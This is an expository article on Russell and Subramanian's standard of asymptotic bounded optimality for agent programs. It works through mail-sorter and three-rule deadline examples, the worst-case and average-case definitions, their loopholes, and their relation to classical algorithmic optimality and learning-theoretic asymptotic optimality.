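# Asymptotic bounded optimality: judging agent programs up to a constant factor in machine speed

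## The best program for a fixed machine, and why an exact optimum is fragile

Asymptotic bounded optimality is a standard for judging the programs that control artificial agents, which are systems such as chess players, robots and sorting machines that take in information and act on it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, 1995) proposed it as a looser form of a standard called bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal if no other program would do better on the same computer in the same environment. The looser standard also accepts a program that falls short of this, provided that a computer faster by some constant factor would make up the difference.

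Both standards respond to the old difficulty that thinking takes time, which the classical ideal of perfect rationality ignores. A perfectly rational agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* includes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person must bet money on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

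The economist Herbert Simon wanted a theory for agents with limited time and ability to calculate. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means looking through the options until one reaches a preset "aspiration level" and then stopping. Russell and Subramanian grant that this describes much real behaviour, but object that it gives designers little general guidance. A designer can sometimes calculate the best aspiration level, but that leaves the rest of the agent's design unchanged, and a quite different design might do better.

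### Agents, programs and machines

Defining "the best design" precisely requires separating what an agent does from the code that makes it do so. The agent function describes the behaviour abstractly, by specifying the action at each instant for every possible history of percepts (the inputs from the agent's sensors so far). That action can be the null action, which means doing nothing yet. The agent program is the code, and the machine, M, is the fixed computer that runs it step by step. In each time step, M executes a finite number of instructions, updates the program's internal state and outputs an action, often the null action because the program is still working.

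A program and a machine together determine an agent function. The same code produces a different function on a slower machine because its answers come later.

The environment consists of a set of states with a starting state, a rule that determines the next state from the present state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines what the agent perceives. A utility function assigns a number to the whole history of states. This function is the designer's, and the agent need not contain a copy of it. The value of a program l, written V(l, M, E), is the utility of the history produced by running l on M in an environment E. If the designer does not know which environment the agent will meet, they can use a class of environments, **E**, with a probability for each member. V(l, M, **E**) is then the average of the program's values in these environments, weighted by their probabilities.

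A program is bounded-optimal for M and **E** if it maximises V(l, M, **E**) over all the programs l that M can run.

M has finite memory, so there are finitely many such programs and at least one of them is optimal. Russell and Subramanian's example is tournament chess on a personal computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2^26 bits, or about 67 million, enough for 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Only a small fraction of them play legal chess, but at least one of those has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters. Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that the aim was a definition of intelligence that necessarily has a solution, whereas nobody can solve the problem that perfect rationality poses.

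We optimise over programs rather than actions because the best agent function is usually one that no program on M can produce. A chess program could search every line to the end of the game and pick the best move, but it would lose on time. Such a program has what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, meaning that it eventually computes the choice that was right when deliberation began. They remark that in chess the answer may come 10^50 times too late.

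Optimising over deliberations does not escape the problem either. This approach, which they call metalevel rationality and connect with the statistician I. J. Good, looks for the best combination of computations and resulting action for each decision. But finding that combination is also a computation, often a harder one than the original decision, and the theory ignores the time it takes. Optimising over programs counts all of this time, because any time a program spends thinking, or deciding what to think about, affects when it acts and therefore affects V. Programs are also what designers actually choose. Russell says more bluntly that the question of what an agent should do when it cannot calculate what it should do has no answer, and that one can only ask which configuration of the agent will do best on average.

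### Three kinds of time pressure

Russell and Subramanian work this out for a mail-sorting machine. It scans the zip code on a letter, typed or handwritten, and sends the letter to a bin. Choosing the right bin scores 1 and the wrong bin 0, and letters the machine cannot read with enough confidence can go to a reject bin. If the next letter arrives before the machine has disposed of the current one, the machine jams. Each letter is a separate episode with no effect on later ones, so a program that does better on single letters also does better on a whole day's mail.

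What counts as the best program depends on how time enters the utility function, and there are several ways it could. Suppose the feeder dropped a letter exactly every seven seconds. The sorter would then face a fixed deadline: any action within the seven seconds is worth the same as any other moment's, and an action afterwards is worth nothing. Or suppose that each letter waited politely for the sorter to finish, while every second of running cost a fixed amount c. That would be a fixed time cost, the situation of someone who keeps a taxi waiting. (Strictly speaking no environment has a fixed time cost, because losses cannot mount for ever when utility has a finite range. For short delays it is a good approximation.)

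The real sorter instead faces what Russell and Subramanian call a stochastic deadline. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the designer knows only the probability distribution of the next arrival. In the version they treat, a signal called a herald announces the deadline when it comes, and an agent that responds at once still meets it. They set aside the case with no herald. Their example is a researcher who keeps improving a paper at the risk that somebody else publishes first.

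The model of programs is deliberately simple. The designer has a library of decision rules, each a black box that takes the input and recommends an action. A rule has a run time t and a quality q, the expected reward from following its recommendation. In the mail sorter, the rules would be neural networks of different sizes, with larger ones reading more accurately but taking longer. A program is a fixed sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order on the same input until the deadline arrives or the sequence ends, then acts on the recommendation of the highest-quality rule that has finished. Rules do not share work, so a large network cannot reuse the computation of a small one that ran before it.

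With a fixed deadline, the bounded-optimal program in this model is the single rule with the highest quality among those that finish in time. With a fixed time cost, it is the single rule with the largest q − ct. In both cases, a second rule would only use up time. With a stochastic deadline, running more than one rule can help, because a quick rule provides a rough answer in case the deadline arrives while a slower rule is still running.

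The benefit of running a sequence of networks instead of one depends on the case. Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter with forty available networks, whose run times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that runs for t seconds has an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). At the best arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence produced some 7% more utility per second than the best single network. The gain is modest, but it needs no extra hardware, and the sorting chip they modeled used a single network. The sequence also held up better than the single network as arrival times became more variable.

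### Three rules and a ten-second window

A smaller example of theirs makes it possible to do the sums by hand. There are three rules:

- r1, with quality 0.2 and a run time of 2 seconds
- r2, with quality 0.5 and a run time of 5 seconds
- r3, with quality 0.7 and a run time of 7 seconds

The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and a herald announces it. An agent that has not finished any rule by then gets nothing.

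The convenient tool here is the performance profile of a program: the quality of the answer it would give if the deadline fell at time t, as a function of t. For the sequence r1 r2 the profile is 0 for the first 2 seconds, then 0.2 while r2 runs, then 0.5 from the seventh second on. Because the deadline is uniform, the value of a program is the area under its profile up to 10 seconds, divided by 10:

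V(r1 r2) = (5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.25

V(r2) = (5 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.25

V(r3) = (3 × 0.7) / 10 = 0.21

So r1 r2 ties with r2 alone, while r1 alone earns only 0.16. r3, the most accurate rule, does worse than r2 or r1 r2 because it so often fails to finish. Running r1 first provides an answer of quality 0.2 during the 5 seconds that r2 takes, which adds 1.0 to the area, but it also delays r2's answer of quality 0.5 by 2 seconds, which subtracts 1.0. Adding r3 to the end of r1 r2 or r2 changes nothing, since r3 would then finish at 14 or 12 seconds, after the last possible deadline. No sequence of these rules does better than 0.25, so r2, r1 r2, r2 r3 and r1 r2 r3 are all bounded-optimal on M.

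Now change the machine. If it runs s times as fast, every run time shrinks by the factor s while the deadline stays where it was. As long as s is at least 0.7, the values become:

V(r1 r2) = V(r2) = 0.5 − 0.25/s

V(r3) = 0.7 − 0.49/s

A faster machine helps r3 more than it helps r1 r2, and the two expressions are equal at s = 1.2. A 20% speed-up makes the third-best choice optimal, and beyond that point r1 r2 is no longer bounded-optimal.

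| Program | Speed 1 | Speed 1.1 | Speed 1.2 | Speed 1.3 | Speed 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 r2, or r2 alone | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.333 |
| r3 alone | 0.210 | 0.255 | 0.292 | 0.323 | 0.373 |
| r2 r3 | 0.250 | 0.273 | 0.292 | 0.323 | 0.373 |

The bottom row is a partial exception. The sequence r2 r3 is optimal on both sides of the switch. On the slower machines r3 never finishes but does no harm, and from s = 1.2 on it finishes just early enough to count. A designer who happened to choose r2 r3 from the four tied programs would not have noticed the switch.

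But this is a lucky result of the round numbers. All three rules give exactly 0.1 of quality per second of run time, which produces many ties. If r1's quality were 0.21 instead of 0.20, the ties that matter would disappear. No sequence would then be best both below and above a speed of 1.19, because the best program would start with r1 r2 below that speed and would be r1 r3 above it.

The loss from keeping the old program is modest in this example, about 5% at a speed of 1.3, but it can be much larger. If the same three rules face a fixed deadline at exactly 7 seconds, the bounded-optimal program on M is r3, which finishes just in time and earns 0.7. On a machine that is 1% slower, r3 needs 7.07 seconds and earns nothing, while r2 would have earned 0.5. A proof that a program is bounded-optimal applies only to a particular machine, and the program may no longer be optimal on a slightly different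 one.

Exact optima can also take a lot of computation to find, even in this simple model. There is always an optimal sequence that runs its rules in increasing order of quality, but a library of n rules still has 2^n such sequences. For a general deadline distribution, Russell and Subramanian find the best one by dynamic programming, in time that grows as n² times the total run time of the rules. They also cite John Binder's result that an algorithm needs exponentially many look-ups in the worst case if it can learn about the deadline distribution only by looking up its value at one time after another. Real agent programs are more complex than short lists of black boxes, and Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve for richer classes of program.

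### The precedent in complexity theory

Computer scientists had already found a way around a similar problem in the study of ordinary algorithms. A simple method for sorting a list of n items compares every item with every other, and the number of steps grows like n². With better methods, such as merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves, the number of steps grows like n log n. For a million items, n² is a trillion, while n log n (with logarithms to base 2) is about 20 million.

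The exact number of steps a program takes depends on how its code is written and on what the processor can do in one instruction. Theorists therefore describe running times with big-O notation, which ignores these details. *Big Omicron and Big Omega and Big Theta* (Knuth, 1976) gives the definition that computer scientists use. A function g(n) belongs to O(f(n)) if there are positive constants C and n0 such that |g(n)| ≤ C f(n) for every n ≥ n0. Because of C, g can be larger than f by any fixed factor, and the bound need not hold for inputs smaller than n0.

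Knuth traces O notation to an 1894 book on number theory. He wrote about it because people were misusing it. They would reject a sorting method "because its running time is O(n²)", although O gives only an upper bound, which an excellent method also satisfies. Claiming that a method is at least that slow requires Ω, the matching notation for lower bounds.

Because of its two constants, big-O notation captures how programs compare on large inputs but not on small ones. Suppose a clumsy programmer writes merge sort so badly that it takes 100 n log n steps, while a neat version of the simple method takes n². The clumsy program is still about 500 times faster on a million items, but it is slower on lists of fewer than about a thousand.

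Theorists ignore constant factors because they change from one computer to the next. Lecture slides from Princeton University use the working assumption that an algorithm's running times on different computers differ only by a constant factor. They give a factor of 10,000 between a VAX-11/780, a computer of the 1970s, and a MacBook Pro of the 2020s. An exact step count for the VAX is of little use now, but the comparison of n log n with n² still holds on the MacBook. Ignoring constant factors also lets a theorist use one algorithm as a subroutine of another, or build on an earlier result, without recounting instructions. Replacing a multiplication by 2 with a one-bit shift may speed up a program, but theorists don't count it as an advance. Russell and Subramanian note that absolute efficiency is still the aim, even though theorists work with asymptotic efficiency.

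They propose treating agents the same way. Strict bounded optimality corresponds to the exact step count. It is the ideal standard, but it is too sensitive to the machine to support many general theorems, so they relax it by a constant factor in machine speed. Roughly, a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some constant k such that the program, run on a machine k times as fast, does at least as well as any program does on the original machine. They speculate that designs that are good in this sense will stay good over fairly wide changes in speed, memory and environment complexity, provided that the computer is neither so small that every small change matters nor so powerful that it can compute the perfect decision.

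The three rules illustrate which programs meet such a standard. With the uniform deadline, r3 alone is not bounded-optimal on M, but on a machine 9% faster it earns 0.25, as much as the best programs earn on M. No speedup is enough for r1 alone, because its answers have a quality of 0.2 and it would earn only 0.2 even on an infinitely fast machine.

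## The definition, clause by clause

Russell and Subramanian give two versions of the definition, one for the worst case and one for the average. The worst-case version needs a number n(E) for the complexity of each environment E, such as the number of cities on a travelling salesperson's route. Write V*(l, M, n, **E**) for the lowest value that a program l earns on the machine M in any environment of complexity n in the class **E**. Then l is worst-case asymptotically bounded-optimal (ABO) in **E** on M if there are constants k and n0 such that, for every rival program l' and every n above n0,

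V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l', M, n, **E**)

The average-case version uses the expected value over the whole class, and has no n and no n0. A program l is average-case ABO if there is a constant k such that, for every rival l',

V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l', M, **E**)

In both versions, the same constants must serve against every rival.

Here kM is the machine M with either k times the speed or k times the memory. A program that passes on the faster machine is timewise ABO, and one that passes with the larger memory is spacewise ABO. Only the program under test runs on kM. The programs it is compared with run on M, and the environment doesn't change. In the mail sorter, letters arrive at the same rate as before, so the faster machine executes k times as many instructions between letters. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that passes the worst-case version as "basically along the right lines".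 They use that version for their theorems and remark that the average-case version gives almost identical results.

A program can satisfy the average-case version but fail the worst-case version. A bounded-optimal program always satisfies the average-case version with k = 1, because no program on M has a higher expected value. Some program on M is always bounded-optimal, so an average-case ABO program always exists. But a bounded-optimal program may still do terribly in one rare environment at each level of complexity, where a more cautious program would do better. If extra speed does not fix this, the bounded-optimal program fails the worst-case version for every k.

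The definition also takes each program's worst case separately. Suppose there are two environments of complexity n, and l scores 0.5 in both, while l' scores 0.5 in one and 1 in the other. Both programs have a lowest value of 0.5, so l passes at this n even though it scores half as much as l' in one environment and no more in the other.

### Why the machine gets faster and the program does not get longer

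In big-O notation the constant multiplies the running time. Russell and Subramanian instead multiply the machine's speed by k, and they explain why in a footnote. For an ordinary algorithm the two are equivalent, since ten seconds on M do the same work as one second on a machine ten times as fast. But agent programs decide for themselves when to stop, trading a better answer against the time it takes. Stopping is part of the program's behavior, so one cannot simply have it run longer.

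The example of the taxi kept waiting, where each second subtracts a fixed amount from the score, shows the difference. Suppose that amount is 0.05. The decision rule r3 has quality 0.7 and a run time of 7 seconds on M, so it scores 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. On a machine twice as fast, it finishes in 3.5 seconds and scores 0.525. If it took 14 seconds on M, it would give the same answer but score 0.

Slowing the whole environment down by the factor k has the same effect as speeding up the machine. Russell and Subramanian mention this option but call it less realistic. In mail sorting, for example, a designer can buy a faster computer but can't control how fast the mail arrives.

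However, a faster machine can make a program do worse if the task penalizes acting too early, as a race penalizes a false start. A program that times its start by counting its own instructions might start on time on M but too early on 2M. It could be bounded-optimal on M, and so average-case ABO with k = 1, yet do worse than its rivals with k = 2. It still counts as ABO because the definition requires only that some k works, not that every larger k does too.

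### When complexity has a ceiling

Suppose no environment in the class has a complexity above some number N, and choose n0 = N. The inequality then has to hold only at values of n for which there are no environments, so it holds trivially for any program l. Every program is therefore worst-case ABO in such a class, including one that never acts.

Russell and Subramanian assume that there are classes of unbounded complexity, and the derivation shows that the definition depends on this assumption. The travelling salesperson problem satisfies it, because there are instances with any number of cities, but ordinary chess does not. If complexity means the size of the board, it is always 8, so a program that resigns on its first move is worst-case ABO with n0 = 8. Other measures of a position's complexity don't help, because chess has finitely many positions, so any measure has a maximum and n0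 can be set to it.

Complexity theorists must get round the same obstacle to say how hard chess is. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) lists chess, Go and checkers as complete for exponential time, which means that they are among the hardest problems solvable in exponentially growing time. For chess, this result covers play on n × n boards. It does not apply to the standard board, because its size is fixed.

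Even when the class has no ceiling on complexity, a milder form of the problem remains, because n0 can be any number and a program can do anything below it. A route planner that works properly only for more than a billion cities could be ABO but useless. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) lists this among the common criticisms of complexity theory as a whole. An asymptotic statement need not logically imply anything about the finite sizes that people care about, and no finite amount of data can confirm or refute it. Likewise, an agent program that loses to a rival at every complexity tested may still be ABO with a larger n0.

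Aaronson does not think this invalidates complexity theory. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n. They know this label can mislead, since a method that takes 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one that takes n^10000. Such cases rarely arise, so theorists have grown comfortable with the label. Aaronson lists why such cases are so rare among the open questions. A designer who relies on ABO similarly assumes that k and n0 will usually be small, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

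### A fast enough machine excuses any finite delay

The average-case version has no n0, so the program that resigns at once no longer passes. But it is still easy to satisfy in a class with a largest complexity. Suppose a program is calculatively rational, meaning that it eventually computes the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. Suppose also that it never needs more than B instructions to reach a choice, and that M executes s instructions per time step. Let k = B/s. On kM the program finishes deliberating within the time step in which it began, so its choice is still right. It therefore behaves exactly like the perfectly rational agent. No agent has a higher expected value, including any agent on M, so the program is average-case ABO.

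This covers Russell and Subramanian's chess program, whose right move may come 10^50 times too late. On a machine 10^50 times as fast it moves in time and plays as well as anything can. By the letter of the definition it is ABO on the original machine, along with the best program that fits there. (The right move here has to be the one with the best expected score against the actual opponents. A program that searches for the best move against a perfect opponent might not pass at any speed. Against fallible grandmasters, a rival that sets traps could win games that such a program only draws.)

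To reach 10^50, engineers would need more than twelve successive improvements in speed, each by a factor of 10,000.

Russell and Subramanian answer this by saying they would be happy with an ABO program for a nontrivial environment on a nontrivial machine "unless k were enormous". But this condition is not part of the definition, and they don't say how large "enormous" is. In a class with bounded complexity, only this condition separates the slow chess program from a good one. Calling a program average-case ABO without giving k therefore tells a designer very little, and even a modest k can allow a large loss of value.

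A bound on the run time is not essential either. Suppose that complexity has no ceiling, perfect choices earn 1 in every environment, nothing earns less than 0, and the best program on M averages 0.9. A calculatively rational program then does at least as well if it is on time in environments that make up 90% of the probability. Some finite k achieves this, provided that the program's run time is bounded within each environment. With bounded utilities, the same reasoning applies whenever the best program on M falls short of perfection by any margin.

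The worst-case version is much stricter once complexity can grow. Suppose that the value of an answer falls with the time it takes, that an exhaustive search takes 2^n steps on a problem of complexity n, and that a cleverer method takes n³. If the search runs on a machine a million times as fast as the one running the cleverer method, it keeps up only as far as n = 35. If its machine is a billion times as fast, it keeps up as far as n = 46. Each further speed-up raises this limit only a little, and no constant k is enough for all large n, so the search is not worst-case ABO.

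### Fixed deadlines favour giving up

Growing complexity creates a separate difficulty when there is a deadline. Suppose an agent has one second to sort a list of n items. It scores 1 for a correctly sorted list, 0 for a wrong or late one, and 0.1 if it declines the job. M executes a billion instructions a second, and just reading the list takes n instructions. For lists of more than a billion items, no program on M can guarantee a sorted list in time, so the best it can do is decline and score 0.1.

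A program that declines every list earns 0.1 on M at every n. No other program can guarantee more on lists of over a billion items, so this one is worst-case ABO, with k = 1 and n0 equal to a billion.

Merge sort fails this standard if it never declines a list, even though it is more useful than the program that always declines, which passes. If merge sort takes n log n instructions, it can sort about 40 million items within the second, and it scores 1 on every list up to that length. But however fast kM is, some lists are too long for it, and on those merge sort scores 0 while the program that always declines scores 0.1. One extra line of code, telling merge sort to decline any list of more than 40 million items, would make it ABO as well.

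A program that immediately takes the best default action satisfies the definition whenever the deadline stays fixed while the time needed for a worthwhile answer grows without limit. Above some n0, no program on M can finish the hardest cases, and for any fixed k there are larger cases that no program on kM can finish. No program can then do better than the default action. A fixed loss of utility per second has the same effect once waiting for the answer loses more utility than the answer provides. In the spacewise version, the same problem arises when memory is fixed and tasks need ever more of it.

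Deadlines must therefore grow with n, and how quickly they grow determines which programs are ABO. Let M have time for 10 n log n instructions on a list of n items. Merge sort meets this deadline. A simple method that takes n² instructions is not ABO, because for every k it misses the deadline on kM once lists are long enough. If the deadline allows n² instructions instead, the simple method meets it too, and is as good as merge sort because an early answer earns no bonus. If the deadline grows only in proportion to n, and all the other programs sort by comparing items, none of them can meet it on long enough lists, so the program that always declines is ABO again.

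The mail sorter avoids these problems because its model is simplified. Russell and Subramanian point out in another footnote that the quality of a decision rule in this model depends only on how long it runs, not on the input's complexity. A network that reads letters well in seven seconds reads all of them equally well, so harder letters never make a seven-second deadline too short. They also note that the worst case and the average case are therefore the same. In most tasks, harder inputs take longer or give worse results, so the designer has to specify how the deadline changes with the input.

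### The choice of complexity measure

Russell and Subramanian ask only that n(E) be "a suitable measure" of an environment's complexity, and leave the choice to the analyst. If the analyst gave every environment the same number, complexity would have an upper limit and every program would pass. That measure is plainly unsuitable, but two sensible measures can also lead to opposite verdicts on the same program.

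Suppose engineers want to connect a number of towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and they know the cost of each link they could build. A standard method, Prim's algorithm, starts from one town and repeatedly adds the cheapest link from a connected town to an unconnected one. A programmer can store the costs in a table with an entry for every pair of towns, and the method then takes about v² steps for v towns. Or the programmer can list only the possible links and keep the candidates in a heap, a data structure that makes the cheapest one quick to find. The method then takes about e log v steps for e possible links. This example assumes that the towns can all be connected, and that a correct answer is always worth something but less the later it comes.

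Let complexity be the number of towns. In the hardest networks with n towns, every pair has a possible link, which makes about n²/2 links. Any correct program has to read all of them, because a link it skipped might have been the cheapest. So no other program can improve on the table version by more than a constant factor, and the table version is worst-case ABO.

Now suppose complexity is the number of possible links, while the program, machine and networks stay the same. With n links, the table version is slowest on networks with the most towns, which have n + 1 towns and no loops. It takes about n² steps on these, while the list version takes at most about n log n on any network with n links. For a million links, that is a trillion steps against 20 million, and the ratio keeps growing with n. No constant k can make up for this, so the table version is not ABO.

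Both measures are legitimate. Counting links makes more sense if the agent will mostly meet sparse networks, like those on road maps, and counting towns is reasonable if nearly every pair of towns has a possible link. But to choose between them on these grounds, the analyst needs to know which environments the agent is likely to meet. The average-case definition includes that knowledge explicitly, as a probability for each environment. These probabilities are hard to supply, however. Aaronson remarks that average-case analysis presupposes reasonable probability distributions over inputs, and that it is hard to explain which inputs "normally arise in practice".

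### Growing complexity and growing experience

In asymptotic bounded optimality, "asymptotic" refers to the growing complexity of the environment. Learning theorists use the word differently, to describe how well an agent does as it gains experience in a single environment that it does not know at the start.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two such standards for policies, which are rules that choose an action for every possible history. Both use the gap, at each moment, between the future reward the policy will earn and the future reward the best policy for that environment would earn from the same point. A discount function makes later rewards count for less. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero over time in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over time shrinks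 to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

These definitions include no machine M and don't limit how much computation a policy needs. They also compare a learning agent with a policy made for an environment that the agent has yet to discover, whereas ABO compares a program with other programs on M. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. Their proof uses an environment with two actions, up and down, in which up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 0. To be strongly optimal there, an agent must eventually stop choosing down many times in a row. But then it will do badly in a second environment, where a long enough run of down unlocks a reward of 1 for every later down. The agent never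 makes that run, so it cannot tell the two environments apart.

Weakly optimal policies exist for some discount functions, but Lattimore and Hutter showed that none of them is computable. For any computable policy, there is an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. The policy never receives a reward, even though a reward of 1 is available at every step.

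Both results are about deterministic policies. A random policy, by contrast, can let its chance of exploring fall to zero and still explore infinitely often, for instance by exploring with probability 1/t at step t, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) explain in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Their agent explores more when it expects to learn more. They proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that it does not become more and more farsighted. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) obtained a similar guarantee for an agent that keeps no model of its environment and directly predicts the reward that will follow each action. In the limit, it comes within any chosen margin ε of the optimum if the predictors it considers include the true one.

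A program can meet either kind of standard without meeting the other. The mail sorter's networks can be ABO without learning anything while running, since every letter is a separate episode. A learning agent can be asymptotically optimal and need far more computation for each step than any real machine could provide. Lattimore and Hutter also point out that an agent that enters an inescapable, disastrous state by mistake counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from there. Russell and Subramanian evaluate a program over its whole history, so an early disaster counts against it in full.

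## Classically optimal algorithms as a special case, and where the equivalence needs repair

An ordinary algorithm is a very simple agent. It receives one percept, the input, computes for a while, and then takes one action, outputting its answer. Russell and Subramanian use this to show that the optimal algorithms of classical complexity theory are a special case of ABO programs.

Write T*(a, n) for the longest time that an algorithm a takes on any input of size n. The algorithm is classically optimal if there are constants k and n0 such that, for every rival a' that solves the same problem and every n above n0,

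T*(a, n) ≤ k T*(a', n)

The definition of a classically optimal algorithm looks like that of worst-case ABO, with running times in place of values. The connection between them relies on a classical task environment, where a program's value depends only on whether its output is correct and how long it takes. A correct output after time t earns u(t), where u is a positive decreasing function such as 1/(1 + t), and a wrong output earns 0. Each input is a separate environment whose complexity is the size of the input.

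According to their Theorem 8, a program is classically optimal for a problem if and only if it is timewise worst-case ABO in the corresponding class of classical task environments. They credit the computer scientist Bart Selman with suggesting the connection. As proof, they say only that the theorem follows directly from the definitions.

### The proof, with merge sort as the example

Suppose that l and l' both solve the problem. Since u falls as time passes, a program earns its lowest value at size n on its slowest input of that size:

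V*(l', M, n, **E**) = u(T*(l', n))

On kM, each run of l takes 1/k of the time it took on M:

V*(l, kM, n, **E**) = u(T*(l, n)/k)

So the ABO condition becomes

u(T*(l, n)/k) ≥ u(T*(l', n))

Because u is decreasing, this holds exactly when T*(l, n)/k ≤ T*(l', n). Multiplying by k gives the condition for classical optimality, with the same k and the same n0. This condition does not depend on u, so the same programs are ABO whether a late answer loses value slowly, as with 1/(1 + t), or fast, as with e^(−t).

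The clumsy merge sort needs 100 n log n steps to sort a list of n items. Aalto University's *Asymptotic lower bounds* assumes that a sorting program can learn about items only by comparing two at a time, and not, for example, by reading the binary digits that encode them. The program must distinguish all n! possible orders of n different items. Each comparison has two outcomes, so t comparisons distinguish at most 2^t orders. Under this assumption, every rival to the merge sort therefore needs at least log(n!) comparisons in its worst case (with logarithms to base 2), which is more than half of n log n for n above 7.

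On a machine 200 times as fast as M, the clumsy merge sort finishes in the time M takes for ½ n log n steps, so it is ABO with k = 200 and n0 = 7. For a million items, it takes about 2 billion steps, which the faster machine completes in the time M takes for 10 million. No program on M can guarantee a sorted list in fewer than about 18.5 million steps. The simple n²-step method fails here, as it did when the deadline grew like n log n.

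### What the short proof passes over

Suppose a version of merge sort returns nonsense for lists of fewer than a thousand items. It is still worst-case ABO, with n0 = 1000, but it isn't classically optimal because it doesn't solve the sorting problem. A programmer can easily fix this by adding a slow but correct routine for short lists, which changes nothing above n0. Larger inputs need no such fix as long as some rival is always right. A single wrong answer at a size above n0 would reduce the program's lowest value to 0, below the rival's, so the program would not be worst-case ABO.

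The proof also needs u to be strictly decreasing. Suppose a correct answer after t seconds is worth 1/t for the first thousand seconds and 1/1000 after that. Once lists are long enough, every correct program takes more than a thousand seconds and has value 1/1000, so the n² method is ABO along with merge sort. Classically optimal programs are still ABO here, but the converse fails. Flat stretches matter much less if the value keeps dropping after them. If the value halves after 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and stays constant in between, two programs with equal value differ in time by less than a factor of 2, and doubling k makes up for that.

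A less obvious gap is that the classical definition compares an algorithm only with others that solve the problem, whereas ABO compares a program with every program that runs on M, including those that are right only at some sizes. Suppose the input is a row of n marks, and the question is whether n has some property that is hard to compute. Such questions exist, because Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* that for any computable bound there is a yes-or-no question that takes longer than the bound for all but finitely many n. Suppose also that the fastest program on M that is always right takes 2^n steps.

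The possible programs include one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. At each n, one of them is right, and it answers in a single step. An ABO program would have to match both, so it would have to answer every large input within k steps. The program that takes 2^n steps fails this requirement, even though no program that solves the problem is faster. Theorem 8 therefore needs a restriction that it does not state, which is that an ABO program is compared only with programs that are right on every input. The rest of this section assumes it.

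### A rival with a table of answers

Both definitions require the same k and n0 to work against every rival program, which causes trouble if programs can be arbitrarily long. Russell and Subramanian give each machine a finite set of programs in their general framework, but for classical task environments they specify a universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer with unlimited memory that accepts programs of any length.

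If a problem has finitely many inputs of each size and l is any program that solves it, then for any size N there is another program, l_N, that contains a table of the right answers to all inputs of size N. It reads the input symbol by symbol, following a branch of the table at each one, and copies out the answer it reaches. If the input has a different size, l_N starts again and runs l. So l_N is right on every input, and at size N it takes at most c(N + m) steps, where m is the length of the longest answer in the table and c is a constant that does not depend on N.

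If l is classically optimal with constants k and n0, then for every N above n0,

T*(l, N) ≤ k T*(l_N, N) ≤ kc(N + m)

A different rival sets the bound at each N, but k is the same throughout, so l must run in time proportional to the time needed to read the input and write the answer. If no program for a problem is that fast, none is classically optimal. For example, deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n × n board takes exponential time, so no program for this problem is classically optimal or worst-case ABO. Theorem 8 is still true for such problems, but only because neither kind of program exists.

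Nobody could write these rival programs in practice, because filling in the table for 100 × 100 boards would require solving every position on them first. But the definition compares l with all possible programs, however hard they would be to find.

The argument assumes that M follows a branch in the program in one step, however long the program is. Theorists usually count steps this way. But a universal Turing machine that stores its program on a tape would have to move along the tape to find the right one of the roughly 2^N entries in the table. That could take longer than computing the answer, and the argument would then fail in this form.

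Researchers in computational geometry have published closely related arguments about instance optimality, a stricter standard that requires an algorithm to be within a constant factor of every rival on each individual input, not just on the worst input of each size. Finding the convex hull of n points, the tightest convex outline around them, takes on the order of n log n steps in the worst case. But Afshani, Barbay and Chan (2015), in *Instance-Optimal Geometric Algorithms*, point out that for any particular sequence of n points, someone can write an algorithm tailored to that sequence that needs only about n steps on it. Cardinal, Dallant and Iacono (2021), in *An Instance-optimal Algorithm for Bichromatic Rectangular Visibility*, argue more generally that a specialized algorithm can check whether the input is the one it expects and, if so, return a stored answer. They conclude that no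 algorithm is instance-optimal for a problem that cannot be solved in linear time. This specialized algorithm stores the answer to one input, whereas l_N has to store the answers to all inputs of one size, because ABO looks at the worst of them.

If programs can only compare items, merge sort remains asymptotically bounded optimal even against a program that stores a table of all the orders of N items. That program must still find out which order it has been given, which takes log(N!) comparisons. The counting argument applies at each size separately and to programs of any length, so k = 200 and n0 = 7 remain valid.

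Afshani and colleagues make instance optimality achievable in a similar way, by limiting what competing algorithms can exploit. They measure each algorithm's time on the input order that makes it slowest, and they allow only certain kinds of test on the coordinates. Under these rules, a version of a known algorithm for the convex hull in the plane is within a constant factor of every competitor on every set of points. The guarantee covers only algorithms that follow these rules. Merge sort is not within a constant factor of a program that can read the digits of its items, because such a program can sort n whole numbers between 1 and n in time proportional to n by putting each number into its own numbered bin. Similarly, for a problem about red and blue points, Cardinal and colleagues have an instance-optimal algorithm if competitors can only compare coordinates, but no such algorithm exists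 if competitors can make more general linear tests.

### Letting the constants depend on the rival

Another repair is to let the constants depend on the rival. Each table program l_N is then harmless, because n0 can be N. Theorists usually treat lower bounds the same way. When they say that a problem requires Ω(n log n) steps, they mean that every algorithm for it has a running time of Ω(n log n), with its own constants. Theorem 8 still holds if both definitions are changed together, because its proof compares l with one rival at one size at a time.

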